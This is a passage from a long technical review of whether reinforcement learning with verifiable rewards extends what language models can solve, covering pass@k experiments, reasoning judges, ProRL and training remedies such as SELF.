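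Silver and Sutton mostly make forecasts. They say that more efficient ways of thinking than human language "surely exist" and that a self-learning system can in principle discover them. They also call it highly unlikely that human language is the optimal medium for computation. That may well be right, but a system can beat every person without being optimal. In the abstract of his talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) does call the transition from human data to experience "inevitable". But developers could complete that transition and find that their systems had mostly become better at using known ideas.

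Karpathy's remarks support both sides. According to James's notes on his talk *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, reinforcement learning could give language models thinking strategies completely different from human ones, with AlphaGo's move 37 as the precedent. By December 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy was describing models that had learned through RLVR to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they worked something out. He thought these strategies developed spontaneously, but any mathematics teacher would recognise them. Training can evidently lead a model to a method that nobody showed it during that training, even if people already knew the method.

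In a later success, a model from the AI company Anthropic found a counterexample in 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg calls the counterexample "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". His explanation, that there are too many polynomials for people to check but not for machines, relies on search and involves no new concept.

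Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, though The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a great deal from such models. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was valued at $5 billion and planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, says in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pretraining and no human data.

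A system trained without human text would have to form every concept for itself, including the ones people already have. If it became superhuman, that would show that human text isn't necessary for superhuman performance, but not whether a language model, which starts with the concepts in that text, needs any others to become superhuman.

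## Whether training only makes the base model's own solutions more frequent

The forecast that reinforcement learning will produce new concepts assumes that reward can teach a model things it didn't learn from text. Researchers can test part of this assumption because some developers publish a model both before and after RLVR. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues compared a range of such pairs. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when both models had many attempts at each problem, the base models caught up and usually solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model could already produce.

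### The comparison

The mathematics experiments used three base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. Another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had already trained these models with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. The experiments also included two trained models with stronger contest results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The test sets ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic, to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

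Each model wrote 128 answers per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the small contest sets, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The prompts contained no worked examples, because examples might have taught the base models something. Without them, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so omitting the examples probably made these models look weaker than they were.

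On Minerva, a test set with many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. On AIME24, the trained models with the strong contest results started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but also fell behind as k increased.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from the Omni-MATH collection and held back another 821 for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved as training went on.

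| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the test problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by about three more points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

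The crossing is also less universal than the headline result suggests. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, models trained with six different algorithms all had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. The largest lead was 97.4% to 96.2%, or six problems. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the model trained with Reinforce++ led the base model by 69.7% to 69.1%. These differences are too small to show that training extended coverage, but they suggest that whether coverage falls depends on the algorithm, the problems and the length of training.

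### How the curves can cross

An example with two problems reproduces the effect. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and B never. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A, and it solves B with probability 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, so its average pass@256 is about 99.7%. The trained model's average cannot exceed 50%, and the base model's is higher from seven attempts onward.

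Training on correct answers could destroy the model's ability to solve B. With eight samples per problem, the base model produces at least one correct answer to A in 94% of groups but to B in only 15%, so most of the early updates come from A. Both problems use the same network, so if A can be solved with algebra and B needs a diagram, training can make the model use algebra on B as well. Once B's groups contain only failures, GRPO has no signal to make the model use diagrams again.

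The real models show the same pattern. On Minerva, training Qwen2.5-7B increased the number of problems it solved nearly every time and reduced the number it solved occasionally. It also increased the number it never solved.

Less varied output seems to explain only a small part of why the trained model falls behind the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the gap narrowed only a little. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training, instead of the standard eight, also helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Adding the optional penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising if drift causes the loss of coverage.

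### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model solved, because totals alone would not show whether a trained model had lost ten problems and gained eight others. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 afterwards, and only one of the 20 was new. The lists are short, though, and a problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts can enter or leave one by luck.

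They then checked whether the base model's rare correct answers came from sound reasoning. For GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, they read every solution that reached the right answer. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of these problems, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25.

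On AIME24, the researchers first removed the problems that the base model could sometimes get right by stating an answer without any working, which left 18. The base model had solved seven of the hard ones. The readers couldn't agree on one because it skipped steps, but they found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. For the trained model, they found one for four of six. So the base model's coverage is not all luck, at least on these problems. But the check required only one sound solution per problem, so it doesn't show what share of the base model's correct answers came from bad reasoning.

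Another test used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average of −log P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For each of two AIME24 problems, the test compared the base model's perplexity on 16 of the trained model's answers with its perplexity on 16 of its own. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model's answers looked like text the base model would readily write.

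Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens detects new ideas poorly. If a base model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If the one token that introduces the decisive trick instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to about 1.27, yet the base model will almost never write the solution. The test can show that a trained model writes in a familiar style, but it could miss a single unfamiliar step.

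### Imitating a stronger model

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another Alibaba model, to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its own much larger reasoning model. The distilled model clearly outscored Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k, while a version trained with RLVR did so only at small k.

This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect an extension of coverage, and that a network with 7 billion parameters has the capacity to learn more than it did in base training. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation introduces reasoning patterns from the teacher, whereas RLVR stays within what the base model can already do.

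Distillation shows only that the student lacked R1's methods, so the contrast is weaker evidence of where new reasoning comes from. DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, starting from a far larger base model. R1's methods may have come from the text its base model was trained on, from the reinforcement learning, or from both.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, pass@k also counts lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which a set of probability problems has only 30 different answers. The base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but picking at random from the 30 answers would solve 99.98% of the problems within 256 attempts.

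They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) stands for that share, then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ. At k = 256, more than 99% of the weight is on values of τ below 2%, so the measure is almost entirely about problems a model solves very rarely. The starting model had already had some tuning. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, it solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, and GRPO raised this to 22.7%. The share solved at least four-fifths of the time rose from 1.1% to 12.0%.

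These large gains are consistent with sharpening. In the example with problems A and B, Cover@0.8 rises from 0 to 50% even though the model has gained nothing new and lost B. The dispute is about rare successes, and a reliability threshold excludes all of them, sound solutions as well as lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude only the correct answers that were reached through unsound reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the ordinary estimator for pass@k but counts an answer as a success only if the chain of thought (the written working) is also correct. An AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin shows why this might matter. The base model's working included the false claim that the rhombus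 must be a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, but its final answer of 480 was right, so pass@k counts it as a success.

There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so they used a language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. They prompted it to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic or concepts, then give a verdict of yes or no. The model judged each solution three times, and they reported results under a lenient rule (at least one yes), a majority rule and a strict rule (three yeses). They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

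They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR. With ordinary pass@k, the base model overtook the trained model at large K, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024, even under the strict rule. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised their solutions.

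The advantage did not appear on every benchmark. The base model found sound solutions within a few attempts on MATH-500 and AMC23, another school contest, so training could add little. The trained model did not improve on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that it had learned from mathematics problems with whole-number answers and that this didn't carry over to physics questions with freer answers. Their evidence for gains at all K therefore comes mainly from two contests.

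### Why rewarding answers might improve reasoning

It isn't obvious that a reward for the final answer should improve the working. Wen and colleagues offer a short proof that it does under GRPO. Let α be the chance that sound working leads to a right answer, β the chance that faulty working does, and p the share of samples with sound working. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group of samples the average advantage is

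(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound working, and −p(α − β)/σ for faulty working.

Training makes sound working more likely on average as long as α is greater than β. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and p is 0.2, the average reward is 0.42. Before division by σ, the average advantage is +0.48 for sound working and −0.12 for faulty working.

The proof concerns averages, and an individual solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets exactly the same advantage as a sound one. The paper acknowledges that if a model has a habit of bad reasoning that happens to give right answers, β can exceed α, and training then reinforces the habit. In a training run reported in the paper, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found faults in a substantial share of those answers.

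The proof is also compatible with sharpening, because training could raise the share of sound solutions from 20% to 80% without producing any new solutions. The case against Yue and colleagues must rest on the measured gap at large K, which depends on the judge.

### How far to trust the judge

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that judge and two larger ones. They copied 720 correct solutions and damaged the copies with simple text edits. In one version they changed only a number in the middle of the working, and in another they replaced only the final answer with a wrong one.

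The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the untouched solutions, 92% of those with a changed number in the working, and 71% of those with a wrong final answer. The two larger judges approved only 18% and 34% of the solutions with wrong answers, but they were no better at detecting the changed numbers. Asking a judge three times helps if its errors are independent, but not much with a kind of error it regularly misses.

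This considerably weakens the evidence from CoT-Pass@K but doesn't eliminate it. One altered number can look like a typo, and it is a much smaller error than treating a rhombus as a square, which the judge did catch. The judges also rejected much of the work by Qwen2.5 models. Requiring approved reasoning lowered those models' pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points across four sets of contest problems, and four judges agreed on the size of the drop to within two points. For newer models the drop was 4.1 points.

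The judges therefore respond to something in the older models' solutions that may not be the logic. Taşaltı and colleagues leave open whether the original judge's scores depend more on a solution's form than on its content. If they do, training that makes a model's answers longer and tidier would raise its CoT-Pass@K score without improving its reasoning.

RLVR can also improve a model's answers without improving its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer and whether an outside checker can recover the answer from that reasoning. On 17 tasks, the checker did worse after RLVR than before. Models could solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning, so training could raise accuracy without making the reasoning better. Both measures improved on tasks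 where RLVR had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. We therefore can't use the general proof about sound reasoning to predict what happens on a given task.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree about the ordinary pass@k curves but disagree about how much of the base model's success at large k is luck. Yue and colleagues had people check the solutions, which is more reliable, but for only a few dozen problems. Most of those came from GSM8K, eight were mathematics problems with pictures, and the rest came from the 2024 AIME, whose solutions were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, and used a contest that the base model can't have seen, but relied on a weak judge. Mathematicians could resolve much of this disagreement by checking the reasoning behind the 32B base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME 2025 problems.

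Even a perfect judge would leave part of the question open. Suppose the base model writes a sound solution to a problem once in 5,000 attempts and the trained model does so once in five. With 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeds about 19% of the time and the trained model almost always. CoT-Pass@1024 would show a large gap, even though the base model could already produce the solution. Whether to call this sharpening depends on how many attempts the base model should be allowed. Li and Liu faced the same difficulty with accessible support.

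Programming tasks avoid some of these problems because they usually come with a set of tests, and a program has to give the right output on all of them. With ten tests and a hundred plausible outputs for each, guessing at random would pass them all once in 10^20 attempts, whereas a guess at an AIME answer is right about once in a thousand. Tests can still miss a fault, but a program that passes them all almost certainly does most of what the task requires.

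Yue and colleagues found much the same curves for code as for mathematics, which is good evidence that guessing alone doesn't explain the crossing. But the code comparison has its own weakness, because neither pair of models started from a base model. One pair started from a Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and the other from a 14B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Their test on mathematics problems with pictures has the same weakness. These experiments show what RLVR adds to a model that has already had other training. Wen and colleagues also cite a contrary coding result, in which a trained model kept its lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

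According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), benchmark design, the quality of the base model and test problems that leaked into training data all confound this debate. The survey also notes that Qwen2.5 models improve even under spurious rewards, which carry no useful information. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from these models, so it is a doubtful guide to what a good reward can teach.

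### Gains that a falling average can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 tends to fall but question whether this shows that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't noticeably raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives on other problems. Most updates in standard training go to problems of this kind, so one would expect average pass@256 to fall whether or not the model has also learned to solve something new.

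They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training problems. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

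Part of this turnover would happen without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. So a problem can move from "unsolvable" to "solvable" just from sampling the same model again.

The result of a further experiment is harder to attribute to chance. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult test sets rose above the base model's. Like Nie and colleagues, they score a failure as −1, so the model can still learn from these problems. Training concentrated on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

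This result shows that RLVR doesn't have to shrink coverage, and that much of the outcome depends on the choice of problems. It is weaker evidence of new reasoning, because a model that learns only to avoid its failed answers has to spread its attempts over other answers. Some of those may be correct solutions that the base model gave too rarely to show up in 256 samples.

### What sharpening would mean for new concepts

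If RLVR only sharpens a model, it adds no new concepts. Any idea in the trained model's solutions would also appear, less often, in the solutions the base model learned to produce from human text. This is probably close to true for the models in these experiments. The nested lists, the hand-checked solutions and the code results all support it, and even the critics' results mostly concern how often a model reasons soundly, not which concepts it uses.

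But none of these models was superhuman. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and people had already set and solved the problems. The experiments tested a modest amount of RLVR on small models well below the level of the best mathematicians, so they can't show what a model would need to surpass those mathematicians, or whether more training would have supplied it.

Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods. They argue that Go programs could learn from scratch because a Go position offers relatively few moves, whereas there are so many possible texts that a language model needs its base training to find any reward. In their view, that training also keeps the model close to familiar solutions, because most departures from them are nonsense and get no reward. To address this, they suggest better ways of exploring and tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again.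 They leave open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

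## Whether longer or harder training extends what a model can solve

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they studied were too short and too narrow. It came from researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, who had trained a small model called ProRL for an unusually long time on an unusually wide range of tasks. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), they argue that coverage stalls only in specialised subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can extend it substantially elsewhere. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) adds that proponents of this argument also blame limited training. Four people who worked on ProRL also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tests the argument, and the results in its October 2026 version mostly contradict it.

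### A longer and broader run

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's recipe. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it isn't a base model in the sense used here. The training set held about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 in logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 in instruction following. Training took about 16,000 processor-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 processors.

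Long runs tend to stall because the model's answers become so alike that they all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. To prevent this, the NVIDIA team sampled at a high temperature, let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. When progress slowed, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training.

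Li and Liu's formula suggests why replacing the reference model could help. In the earlier example, correct answers rose from one in a million of the reference model's outputs to about 2%. If the resulting model becomes the new reference, the same calculation gives more than 99%. The model still has to sample the rare correct answers at some point for this to happen.

In *Scaling Up RL*, average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often ignored the instruction to put its answer between special tags. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The paper gives no results for large numbers of attempts, so its gains are compatible with sharpening.

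### Questions gained and questions lost

Wu and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to each question from models before and after RLVR, then sorted the questions by which model solved them at least once: both ("kept"), only the trained model ("gained"), only the starting model ("lost"), or neither. The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions.

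| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains in every pair. Chance could explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but it can't explain ProRL's 175 against 48, because two models with the same success rates would each solve about as many questions that the other missed.

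But the ratio of losses to gains makes ProRL look worse than it is. Its starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed 841, so there were about three times as many to lose as to gain. ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had failed. Some of the losses also have little to do with reasoning. For an earlier version of ProRL, 26 of the 163 lost questions came from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. With 2,048 attempts at a question, a model that guesses more widely will sometimes hit the right answer.

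The totals also leave out the puzzles from Reasoning Gym, the collection that supplied NVIDIA's logic puzzles. This is a serious omission because proponents of the claim would most expect training to extend what a model can solve on these tasks. Wu and colleagues report 15 of the puzzles separately, and the results vary. The table gives the percentage solved with one attempt and with the largest number of attempts tested.

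| Puzzle | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Start | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| dice | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| leg_counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

In graph colouring, the model must colour points so that no two linked points share a colour. On the hard set, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%. This is a very large practical gain, but it didn't extend the range of puzzles the model could solve, because the starting model also solved every one within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, however, ProRL solved 30% within two attempts and no more after a thousand, while the starting model kept finding new solutions.

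ProRL stayed ahead on arc_1d, boxnet and graph_color_vertex20. Its lead on graph_color_vertex20 probably reflects how often it solves the puzzles rather than which ones it can solve, because the starting model was still catching up quickly at 4,096 attempts and had solved every puzzle in a 15-point version within 512. The most persistent lead is on boxnet, in which the model directs agents that move boxes. There, the starting model needed 16,384 attempts to match ProRL's result with 512.

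Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for such gains. The starting model may get the separate parts of a solution right but rarely all of them together, or it may have the solution but write it in a form the checker rejects. They cleaned up many badly formatted answers before counting, so format should explain less of the remaining lead. Neither explanation involves an unfamiliar idea. Textbook methods for graph colouring, for instance, try colours one point at a time and go back when no colour fits.

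NVIDIA's measures against narrowing only partly worked. Average token entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 0.44 in the starting model to 0.52 in ProRL, so its wording became more varied. But the entropy of its final answers, measured over 32 attempts per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66, which means its answers became less varied. This helps when the most common answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model has fewer chances to find the right one.

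Wu and colleagues also followed the same starting model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Compared with the starting model, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. More training under that recipe therefore reduced coverage. The run was much less varied than NVIDIA's, so it is weaker evidence against longer training combined with variety than against longer training alone.

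In another comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of mathematics problems in two ways, with DAPO and with supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions. On OlympiadBench, supervised training enabled the model to solve 49 new problems but lost it the ability to solve 25, while DAPO gained it 25 and lost it 61. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model, but with 256 attempts it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. The network could therefore learn to solve more problems than it did with DAPO, but, as with distillation in Yue and colleagues' experiments, it did so by imitating solutions it was given.

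### What thousands of failures can show

If a model fails at a problem 8,192 times, its success rate is probably low, but the failures can't show that it is zero, because a language model normally gives every finite text, including every correct solution, some positive probability.

Suppose the model succeeds with probability s at each attempt. Then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for s gives the highest rate compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

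s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.037%, or one success in 2,700 attempts, after 8,192 failures, and about 1.2%, or one in 86, after 256 failures. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million failures.

The dice puzzles show how testing with too few attempts can mislead. At 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 48% of them and ProRL had solved them all. An experimenter who stopped there would have reported a large extension of coverage, but by 8,192 attempts the starting model had solved the rest. Testing on too few problems is just as risky. *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities, based on testing Qwen3-14B on 30 problems before and after 200 steps of training, with up to 64 attempts per problem. The base model did do better at 64 attempts, but that is far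 too little evidence for a general rule.

Because of the sampling method, a question can appear in the tables as gained when training only made an existing solution more likely. Wu and colleagues used a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which limits the program to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on one token with a probability of 1%, and the likelier tokens already add up to 95%. The program will never choose that token, however many attempts it makes. If training raises the token's probability to 6%, the program can choose it, and the solution can appear for the first time.

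A claim that training extended coverage only makes sense if it specifies the number of attempts and the sampling method. Such a claim can still be important. A rise from below 0.037% to 50% of attempts is more than a thousandfold, and if no practical search would have found the solution before, it has entered what Li and Liu call the model's accessible support.

### Why training on some problems harms others

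Wu and colleagues show that expected pass@k could not fall at any k if training multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, as in Li and Liu's formula, and left other questions alone. The losses in coverage must therefore come from something these assumptions leave out. The obvious candidate is interference between questions that share a network, as in the example with problems A and B.

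Nguyen and colleagues examine how an update on one problem affects another. Suppose the model trains on an answer y to problem x, and y′ is a solution to a different problem x′. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of y′ is approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update, and A is the advantage of y. K measures the overlap between the two gradients, or how much an update that makes y more likely also makes y′ more likely. If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely. Even tiny effects can add up, since a fall of 0.75% per update leaves y′ with about a tenth of its original probability after 300 updates.

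The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they stored four of the base model's answers to each problem, and they found that the correct ones became less probable as training went on. Average pass@1 on four test sets kept rising, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, pass@128 tended to fall more when the probability of correct solutions fell more. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that assigns correct solutions lower probability will produce fewer of them.

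The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so training pushed the models towards it on all problems. Code had initially been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark, and the models began to fail problems there that they had solved with code.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF, which changes training in two ways. First, the model trains only on problems where its single most likely answer is wrong, so that easy problems can't dominate the updates. Second, SELF changes the penalty for drifting from the base model. The usual penalty is averaged over the trained model's answers, so an answer the model has stopped giving barely affects it. SELF averages over the base model's answers instead, which penalises the trained model for making them unlikely.

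At the largest numbers of attempts, SELF beat the base model in nine of twelve combinations of model and test set, and GRPO beat it in two. For the 7B Qwen model, SELF raised coverage from 96.0% to 97.8% on MATH-500 and from 66.9% to 71.7% on Minerva, while GRPO lowered both. With one attempt, SELF was nearly as accurate as GRPO. SELF's gains are modest, but it made them without solutions from a stronger model. Together with the earlier experiment that trained only on problems with eight failures, they are strong evidence that RLVR does not have to shrink coverage.

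### Helping the model past its failures

SELF still depends on the model occasionally solving a problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add outside help for problems it doesn't solve. In each round, the student model first makes 256 attempts at every training problem, repeated with three random seeds, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the student can solve, and the student imitates them. Finally, the student trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones while still producing enough successes to learn from. The researchers ran three rounds, measuring that limit again each time.

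They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five starting models failed a combined 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, and the total unsolved fell to 350, which implies that they failed 38 others that the starting models had solved. This is roughly the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found.

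The teacher's solutions bring in material from outside the model, and Cai and colleagues didn't test what imitation alone would have achieved, which weakens the experiment. A few dozen solutions can't contain much new mathematics, but they could easily teach the model to check its work or put its answer where the grader looks for it.

The starting scores also look too low. An 8B model from DeepSeek solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 31% on single attempts for a 1.5B DeepSeek model that was allowed very long answers. The 8B model was probably reaching its length limit or formatting its answers incorrectly, in which case it could have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems. The count of unsolved problems is also hard to reconcile with the scores, which imply 53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the reported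 count is 86. The experiment therefore suggests that a little guidance can make problems a model had failed to solve useful for training, but it doesn't show how much ability the reinforcement learning added.

*ExpRL* (2026) supports the narrower point that ordinary training explores poorly. It adds an exploratory round of reinforcement learning before the usual one, and that first round alone raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Of the compared methods that learn from the model's own fresh samples, plain GRPO narrowed the model's outputs fastest and solved the fewest new training problems.

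### What the model learned before

Another possibility is that supervised training narrows a model before reinforcement learning begins. ProRL and most of the other models in Wu and colleagues' counts had already been trained to imitate written solutions. To separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and gave others supervised training first.

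Reinforcement learning applied directly to a model pretrained on just 4 billion tokens raised its accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and these figures exclude them. Direct reinforcement learning also raised pass@32. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening arises only when reinforcement learning follows supervised training.

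That conclusion goes too far. Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell in models that went straight from base training to RLVR, and they allowed at least 128 attempts, whereas this experiment stopped at 32. A gain at so few attempts can come from making rare solutions more common, which is sharpening. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning also ended with about the same pass@32 as direct reinforcement learning once the model had seen 10 billion tokens. In the first route, supervised training raised coverage and reinforcement learning then lowered it somewhat, while direct reinforcement learning raised it to a similar level. Supervised training alone, with an average of 23 written solutions per problem, reached higher coverage than either route.

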